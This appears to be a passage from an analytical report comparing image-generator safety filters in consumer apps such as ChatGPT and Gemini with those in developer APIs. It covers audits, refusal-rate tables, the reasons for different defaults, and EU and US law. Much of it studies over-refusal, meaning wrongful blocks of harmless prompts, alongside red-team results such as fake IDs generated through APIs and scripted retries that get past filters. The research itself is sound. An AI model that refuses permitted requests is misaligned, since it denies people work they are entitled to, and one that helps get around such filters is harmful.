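That card uses the two-sided exact McNemar test to compare model versions, not surfaces. OpenAI compared each of its two new models with Images 2.0 on three outcomes, for nine policy areas and the total, which makes 60 comparisons. It marked 12 as significant at the 0.05 level without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce up to about three significant results. All 12 concern the shares of harmless and blocked pictures. OpenAI could apply the same test to ChatGPT and the API, but it would have to add allowed prompts.

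### Audits of image generators

No published study appears to have run a controlled, paired test comparing an image model's consumer app with its developer API. AI Forensics, for example, counted the pictures Grok posted but not the requests it refused.

*OVERT* comes closest to measuring this difference. Cheng and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API and through a version of ChatGPT made for the model. They used one set of harmless prompts likely to trigger a refusal and one set of harmful prompts. The table shows the average refusal rates across nine categories and the rates for five of them.

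| Category | Harmless, API | Harmless, ChatGPT | Harmful, API | Harmful, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 18.5% | 51.7% | 57.2% | 76.3% |
| Privacy of individuals | 7.5% | 88.0% | 55.0% | 93.0% |
| Copyright | 5.5% | 47.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% |
| Violence | 15.0% | 34.0% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| Sexual content | 34.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Self-harm | 9.0% | 10.0% | 74.2% | 57.0% |

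ChatGPT was stricter on average, and the gap is far too large to be chance. It refused or drew something harmless for 82.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 67.4% for the API. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, ChatGPT wrongly refuses about two more prompts than the API for each additional harmful picture it avoids. OpenAI's own 2025 test of the chat model's refusals showed a similar trade-off with a later model, though with more wrongful refusals in exchange.

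Cheng and colleagues speculate that OpenAI used the same filters on both surfaces but set them more strictly for the public. The differences between categories suggest to me that the chat model played a large part. Stricter filters should also have raised refusals of harmless sexual prompts, but those rates hardly differed, while refusals in the privacy category rose from 7.5% to 88%. A chat model that declines anything resembling a person's private data would produce that pattern. The study can't settle the question because it measured the products without isolating their filters.

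The comparison also wasn't controlled. The researchers ran about 200 prompts per category through the API but tested only 100 in ChatGPT, by hand. They counted error messages as refusals in one case and searched for key phrases in the other. They also asked DALL·E 3 not to rewrite the prompts, which the chat model may have handled differently from the API. They compared overall rates rather than outcomes for each prompt. These differences could change the size of the gap, though they probably don't explain all of it.

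AI or Not, a company that sells detection software, published a more recent comparison of both surfaces in a press release, *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026). The company tested 16 models and obtained fake identity documents in 69 of 75 attempts. In their apps, ChatGPT, with Images 2.0, and a model from the design company Recraft refused to make such documents for children, but both made them through their APIs.

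The 75 attempts covered 16 models, an average of fewer than five per model across apps and APIs. AI or Not's release doesn't give the number for each surface, so the two contrasts could be based on one attempt each. Both apps cited safety reasons for refusing, which makes a technical fault unlikely, but the same prompt might have succeeded on the next attempt. The finding justifies a larger test. It is the opposite of the forum complaint that OpenAI's API is stricter than ChatGPT, though both could be true because they concern different kinds of content.

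Other audits, including the editing test by Yang and colleagues and *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), have larger samples but cover only APIs. *IMPLICIT-Bench* studied stereotypes by requesting three pictures for each of 1,831 neutral prompts. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%. For prompts about race, Nano Banana 2 failed 44% of the time. Some prompts failed on all three attempts, so these refusals weren't just chance. The researchers saw the same behavior in the app but didn't count it there.

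Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, sent 1,809 prompts about celebrities, characters and logos to 14 models in March 2026. They used APIs for the 11 proprietary models, whose refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for one of Amazon's. Models from the same company ranked next to each other, which suggests that companies share filters or policies across models. An API test can't show whether companies also share them across surfaces.

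### Controlled comparisons of text chatbots

The more careful comparisons of apps and APIs concern text. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the app and the API during one week in October 2025, using the same location and a new conversation each time. They concluded that the apps moderate more than the APIs.

That conclusion depends heavily on who judges the answers. The table applies McNemar's test to their counts of which answer was more moderated.

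| Judge | Gemini: app / API | p-value | ChatGPT: app / API | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, working together | 6 / 4 | 0.75 | 3 / 1 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 0.12 | 18 / 13 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | Below 0.001 | 78 / 5 | Below 0.001 |

Only the verdicts of Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, are strong evidence of a difference. An image test has an advantage because people agree more easily on whether a picture arrived than on whether an answer was evasive. Lipphardt and colleagues also had no harmless statements for comparison, so their study can't measure over-refusal.

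Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) controlled more of the conditions in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They ran every question five times on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, used new browser profiles, and sent each question to the app and the API within seconds. The APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. This suggests that the surface can affect results even when researchers control much of what they can see, although the study didn't measure moderation. The researchers couldn't guarantee that both surfaces ran the same version of a model, because the companies don't disclose it.

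Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the apps' behavior through the APIs by adding published copies of the apps' hidden instructions and changing other settings, but this didn't reliably close the gap. A researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT blocks pictures therefore has to test ChatGPT itself, which is slow. To respect the companies' limits, Wang and colleagues asked no more than 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, running the publisher's 400 prompts five times each would take about 40 hours, not counting the time needed to review the pictures.

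## Reasons for different defaults and the evidence for them

Neither the app nor the API is always the stricter surface. It depends on the company, the kind of picture and sometimes the customer.

| Case | Layer that differed | Stricter surface | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Whole product | ChatGPT | Moderate: a large difference in refusals, but the tests differed between surfaces |
| GPT-4o images, 2025 | Chat-model refusals | Probably ChatGPT | Good on the effect of refusals, but OpenAI didn't label the results by surface |
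| OpenAI's `moderation` setting | Filters | Unknown | Documentation shows only that `low` is looser than `auto`; some developers find `low` stricter than ChatGPT |
| Imagen 3 | Permission to show people | API for adults if the project lacked approval; app for children | Good that the restriction existed, none on how often it applied |
| Nano Banana | Adjustable filters, off by default in the API | Unknown | Weak: documentation and contradictory complaints |
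| Sora 2 | Rules on real people and on age | API | Good on the written rules, no error rates by surface |
| Veo and Omni | Settings and approvals for showing people | Depends on the service and the request | Documentation only, and the app and Veo's API run different models |
| Grok after January 2026 | Account limits and blocks on edits | X, compared with Grok's website and app; API unknown | Good on the fall in revealing pictures on X, no comparable count elsewhere |

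The companies rarely explain these differences directly. Most of the reasons below come from developer guides, rules for teenagers and other documents that each cover either the app or the API. Some are arguments a company could make but apparently hasn't.

### Why an API might be looser

Developers usually know who uses their products. Google relies on this when it advises them to adjust the filters to their application. Its example is video game dialogue, where more dangerous content may be acceptable. Google Cloud warned Imagen customers that the model may not understand context well enough to suit every audience, and asked them to check that the pictures suited theirs. Google doesn't know who reads a publisher's history books, but the publisher knows that its readers are adults who can cope with a picture of a wounded cavalryman.

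This is a good reason to offer settings, but a weaker reason for a loose default, because a default applies to developers who haven't chosen a setting. Developers can also notice an overly strict filter more easily than an overly loose one, because the strict filter leads to errors and complaints, while the loose one lets unsuitable pictures through with nothing to flag them.

As a made-up example, suppose 100 developers make products for children and 100 others need a loose filter for professional work. With a strict default, 90 of the professionals notice the errors and change the setting, which leaves 10 with the wrong one. With a loose default, only half of the developers with young users realize they need to change it, which leaves 50 with the wrong one. The argument for a strict default is weaker if developers need approval to loosen it. Some Imagen customers applied for approval and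 got no answer.

Developers can also add their own moderation. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires those who serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content age-appropriate, which may include content filters, monitoring, age checks and a way to escalate serious cases. A filter built for one school app could well be better than a general one, since the app's developer knows what the pupils are supposed to be drawing.

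The available data gives little reason to assume that developers add moderation without being told to. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) reports that only 3% of the image tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, had any moderation. Seven of nine leading tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. But people who publish tools there aren't necessarily customers of OpenAI or Google, and many may be hobbyists, so the 3% isn't an estimate for paying API developers. No such figure seems to exist for them.

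Some professional work needs pictures that a general filter would block. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, allows medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms, provided the patient or shopper consents to any picture that exposes intimate parts. A filter that blocks all nudity would prevent some of the medical uses.

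Many API customers don't need looser safety defaults for professional work, and professionals use consumer apps too. Professional work is therefore a better argument for exceptions by type of use than for a looser default for everyone with an API account.

A provider also has more control over a developer than over an anonymous app user, because it knows which company holds the account and has a contract with that company. OpenAI reserves the right to audit organizations that serve minors and can suspend those that repeatedly or seriously break its rules. A developer whose whole product depends on the API would lose a lot if it were suspended.

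But the contract binds the developer, while the person who types the prompt may be one of the developer's thousands of customers, whom OpenAI can't identify. An audit also happens after the image has been generated. OpenAI's guidance doesn't give the number of audits it has carried out or of its own customers it has suspended, so it's hard to tell how loose a default the contract can justify.

### Why an API might be stricter

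An API provider often can't tell whether the person typing is a child. Because of this, OpenAI applied limits for under-18s to everyone using the Sora API. The objection is that treating every user as a child is right only if nearly all of them are children.

Suppose a violating picture does nine times as much harm as a wrongful block if the viewer is a child, and the same harm if the viewer is an adult. By the threshold formula, a filter for children should block at a score of 0.1, and a filter for adults at 0.5. If 10% of users are children, a violating picture does on average 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful block (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1), and the best single threshold is about 0.36. If half of users are children, it's about 0.17. Not knowing a user's age is a plausible reason for some extra strictness, but the provider can't work out how much without estimating what share of users are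 children.

API requests can also be automated. If 1% of forbidden requests get past a filter, someone who tries ten times by hand has about a 10% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture, while a script that sends 1,000 requests is almost certain to get one. The European Union gives abuse "at scale" as one reason for the ban in its regulation, though it doesn't single out APIs.

A stricter threshold does little about that. Even if it halved the share that gets through, the script would still succeed 99% of the time. Limits on the number of requests and quick suspensions would probably work better. Mass abuse doesn't require automation either, since thousands of people requested the Grok pictures that AI Forensics collected on X.

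Some API customers have zero data retention, which means the provider generally doesn't keep their prompts and results. OpenAI requires it before developers process personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent if that is different. This protects the children's privacy but makes it harder for OpenAI to find patterns of misuse in past requests, so the filters that run at the time of the request matter more.

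That would justify stricter filters for these accounts, and OpenAI presumably knows which accounts they are. It wouldn't justify a stricter default for the publisher, whose requests OpenAI may be able to review later. OpenAI doesn't say in the guidance whether it adjusts its image filters to make up for the missing records.

### Why an app might be stricter

Many teenagers use consumer apps, and the companies treat them differently from adults. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the model's instructions for adults balance safety with helpfulness and the user's autonomy. OpenAI adds protections against harmful topics for teenagers, along with encouragement to seek support from people in their lives.

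OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) describes the early rollout of age prediction in ChatGPT. An account gets the under-18 version when OpenAI isn't confident about the user's age or has incomplete information, and adults can then verify their age.

This is a reason to be strict with teenagers, but the system also affects adults. Suppose that 1,000 accounts belong to 900 adults and 100 teenagers, and that OpenAI is confident that 80% of the adults are adults. The other 180 adults get the teenage version. Even if OpenAI identifies every teenager, 180 of the 280 people with that version (64%) are adults until they verify their age. An adult who finds ChatGPT stricter than the API may have the teenage version.

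Reputation is another reason. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its written rules for how its models should behave, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as a way to maintain its license to operate. A picture made in ChatGPT carries OpenAI's name more visibly than one made in a publisher's software, so the same picture could do OpenAI more damage if it came from the app. News coverage of historical pictures from Google's Gemini app in February 2024 supports this.

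But the Model Spec covers the models behind all of OpenAI's products, including the API, so it doesn't say that the app should be stricter. Concern for reputation doesn't always make a company more cautious. xAI offered adult content in its own consumer products, and The Decoder's account of Joanne Jang's views in 2025 shows that OpenAI worried about appearing too restrictive. Embarrassment to a company is also a poor measure of harm to other people. A company trying to avoid it might block a harmless picture that journalists would mock and miss a harmful one that nobody outside a school would see.

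App stores set rules of their own. In its explanation of the Google Play policy on AI-generated content, Google makes developers responsible for ensuring that their apps don't generate offensive content or content that may exploit or abuse children. The policy covers apps that generate images from text or other images. It bars sexual deepfakes made without consent and apps whose main purpose is sexual gratification. It doesn't cover productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as drafting emails.

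Google Play's rules apply to a developer's Android app as well as to ChatGPT's, so the publisher of a drawing app sold there has to follow them even if the API's filter is off. The rules can explain why a finished app is stricter than a raw API, but not why two finished apps in the same store differ. If they were the main cause, ChatGPT's Android app should also be stricter than the ChatGPT website. There appears to be no published comparison of the two.

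App stores also have reason to expect more scrutiny. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December the European Commission asked Google Play and Apple's App Store what they had done to limit "nudification" apps, which undress people in photos, and sent similar questions to Google Search and Meta.

### Why an app might be looser

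OpenAI can know more about a person using its app than about a person using a developer's product through the API. When an adult verifies their age in the app, OpenAI has a reason to lift the limits meant for teenagers for that user, whereas a developer's request may include nothing about age. Age verification doesn't justify looser limits on pictures of other people, because being an adult doesn't entitle anyone to make nude images of someone without their consent.

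The app may also have the earlier conversation. If the publisher has spent ten messages discussing a chapter on 19th-century warfare, a request for a bloody field looks less suspicious than it would alone. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app also take educational and documentary purposes into account. But people can invent a purpose, and a developer can supply the same context through a conversational API. In OpenAI's 2025 test, the chat model added wrongful refusals, so the test does not support the idea that a chat model makes an app more lenient.

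Consent features are a stronger reason for different defaults. Sora's cameo feature let people approve the use of their likeness, but the Sora API had no equivalent for human faces. Under European Union regulation, a system intended to make intimate images should have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation", so the consent has to be for the particular picture. A general permission to appear in other people's videos, like the one a cameo recorded, would probably not be enough for an intimate image. A company could reasonably rely on that permission to allow a video of a historian introducing a book and still block a nude of the same historian.

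### Google's claim that the model is safe enough

Google turns the adjustable filters off by default because of "the model's inherent safety". The reasoning makes sense in principle, since a filter adds less protection when the model already refuses most forbidden requests but still has about the same drawbacks.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is forbidden, and a filter catches 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 3% of the others. In a million requests, it catches 950 forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 29,970 harmless ones, or about 32 for each forbidden request caught. If the model itself refuses nine in ten of the forbidden requests, only 100 are left for the filter to catch. It catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks almost as many harmless requests as before, or about 315 for each forbidden request caught.

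The result depends on who sends the requests. If one request in 20 is forbidden and the model refuses nothing, the filter blocks only 0.6 harmless requests for each violation it catches. It could therefore make sense to leave the filter off for a history publisher and turn it on for a free picture website that attracts people looking for nudity. Google's claim that the default covers "most use cases" is compatible with this, but the cases it leaves out may be the risky ones.

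Google gives no figures for the claim, which appears in a general guide for Gemini models where all the examples are text requests. A model that reliably declines to write something harmful may still draw it, because its developers must also teach it what to avoid in pictures.

In OpenAI's April 2026 results for thinking mode, filters caught most of the remaining violations even when the model behaved fairly well. But the tests used OpenAI's models and filters, and prompts far more hostile than normal traffic.

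Google doesn't rely on the model alone, either, because its fixed filters stay on. The claim is therefore convincing only if it is narrowed to the adjustable filters adding little when the model and fixed filters are already in place. Google could test this by running the same prompts with the adjustable filters off and at a medium threshold, then counting how many more violations and harmless pictures are blocked at the medium threshold. It hasn't published a comparison like this for pictures, so the case for the default is plausible but unproven.

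### Is `auto` a default for users of unknown age?

OpenAI describes `auto` in terms similar to those it uses for ChatGPT's limits for teenagers. The setting may exist because OpenAI doesn't know how old an API user is, and the company's later policies give this inference some support. ChatGPT now gives people of uncertain age the under-18 version, and Sora's API applied the under-18 limits to everyone. Treating an unknown person behind a developer's product the same way would be consistent with those policies.

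OpenAI introduced `auto` in April 2025, months before it announced the policy for ChatGPT accounts of uncertain age. That policy therefore can't explain why OpenAI chose the original default, although the same concern might have motivated both.

The `low` setting is also hard to explain if age is the main reason for `auto`. OpenAI might then be expected to ask developers for some assurance about their users' ages before they switch to `low`, just as an adult placed in the under-18 version of ChatGPT has to verify their age to leave it. But developers can apparently choose `low` without telling OpenAI anything about their users' ages. OpenAI may instead rely on the general duties in its guidance on minors, which include adding age-appropriate filters where needed. Those duties would be less necessary if `auto` already matched the teenage level, but they also cover text, which `auto` doesn't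 filter.

This reading remains an inference. Someone could test it by taking requests that ChatGPT allows for verified adults but blocks for teenagers and sending them to the API at both `auto` and `low`. If `auto` blocked nearly all of them and `low` allowed them, the inference would be much stronger. The test would show where OpenAI has set the filter, but not why.

### How the law divides responsibility

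The EU ban uses separate tests for companies that supply a system and companies that use it. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a "provider" is roughly whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system for its own work. A developer who builds an image app on OpenAI's API and sells it under a new name would usually be the app's provider, and couldn't avoid responsibility just because OpenAI supplies the model.

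| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| When the ban applies | The system's purpose is to make forbidden images, or such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate | The deployer uses the system for the purpose of making forbidden images |
| Accidental images | Adequate safeguards and correction of reported misuse protect the provider | Not covered |

The regulation's list of possible safeguards closely matches the layers between a prompt and a picture. It includes cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, restricting use and detecting abuse. The European Union doesn't require the same measures for every system, but the measures must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the forbidden images. An app and an API can therefore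 have different filters, as long as each has adequate protection.

The ban probably limits the loosest available setting more than the default. A provider needs safeguards if its model can produce forbidden images "without requiring significant technical modification". Switching from `auto` to `low`, or turning Google's filters off, changes only one word. A provider that blocked intimate images of real people only at the default setting would struggle to argue that its protection was adequate. This is an interpretation of the text, and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

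The ban is narrower than much of the coverage suggests. It applies to realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It leaves out realistic pictures of partly naked people whose intimate parts aren't visible. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted on X would probably fall outside the ban, although the Dutch court's order covers partial undressing. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, mentions a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini as part of the outrage that led to the ban, but the ban might not have stopped that picture.

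For sexual images of children, the regulation makes an exception where national law provides a defense, such as for safety testing. This could weaken the argument by xAI's lawyers in Amsterdam that such tests would be illegal, but only in countries whose law provides that defense.

Different authorities may supervise two products that use the same model. The EU's AI Office supervises a system, with some exceptions, when the same company or group develops both the system and its general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities generally supervise a system that a separate company builds on OpenAI's API. The Commission supervises AI built into a very large platform such as X, starting with the platform's own risk assessment.

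This division could leave developers' products with less supervision at first. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator for the AI Act when the ban began, and that the appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, but it will deter few developers if there is no regulator to impose it.

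The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced that a rule on the systems that make intimate deepfakes had taken effect. Older laws mainly covered sharing. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, note that the Digital Services Act applies to intimate deepfakes only when people share them on online platforms. A directive that takes effect in 2027 will make it a crime across the EU to produce such material and then make it public. Neither law covers an image that an API returns to a single customer who keeps it private.

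The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, also concerns publication. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This removal duty clearly applies to X and might apply to a developer's app with a public gallery. It probably doesn't apply to an API that only returns images to developers, so it gives a model's maker little reason to choose a stricter default for the API.

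### What a company would have to publish

A company's reason for a safety default can be correct without justifying the threshold it chose. OpenAI may be right to worry about children using apps built on its API, but that doesn't show whether its filter should block 2% or 20% of harmless history pictures. Three kinds of figures would help outsiders judge the threshold.

A company could begin by publishing error rates for each product and moderation setting. OpenAI already reports the share of hostile prompts that produce an image violating its policy, so it could repeat the test for ChatGPT's adult and teenage versions and for the API at `auto` and `low`. It would also need to count refusals of prompts that its policy allows. Rates for broad categories such as violence and sexual content would be enough, and wouldn't reveal how to bypass a filter.

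Those rates don't measure how common misuse is among real customers. To show that, the company would have to report confirmed violations per million pictures by type of customer. It could separate verified businesses from new accounts, and children's products from tools for professionals. If verified publishers almost never made forbidden pictures, a looser default for them would be easy to defend. The company would also have to explain how it found the violations, because customers with zero data retention could appear safer only because nobody can review their old requests.

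A company could get the most useful figures when it changes a default, by randomly assigning new developer accounts to the old or the new setting and comparing violations, wrongful blocks and the share of developers who change the setting. If a stricter new default prevented many violations and few developers changed it, the company would have good evidence for keeping it. If half of the developers immediately loosened it, the old default probably suited them better, though the company would still have to check what they used the looser setting for.

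Google's filters are off by default only for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so Google could compare complaints and violations before and after the default changed. The models changed at the same time, however, so Google would have to run the newer models at both settings to tell the two effects apart.
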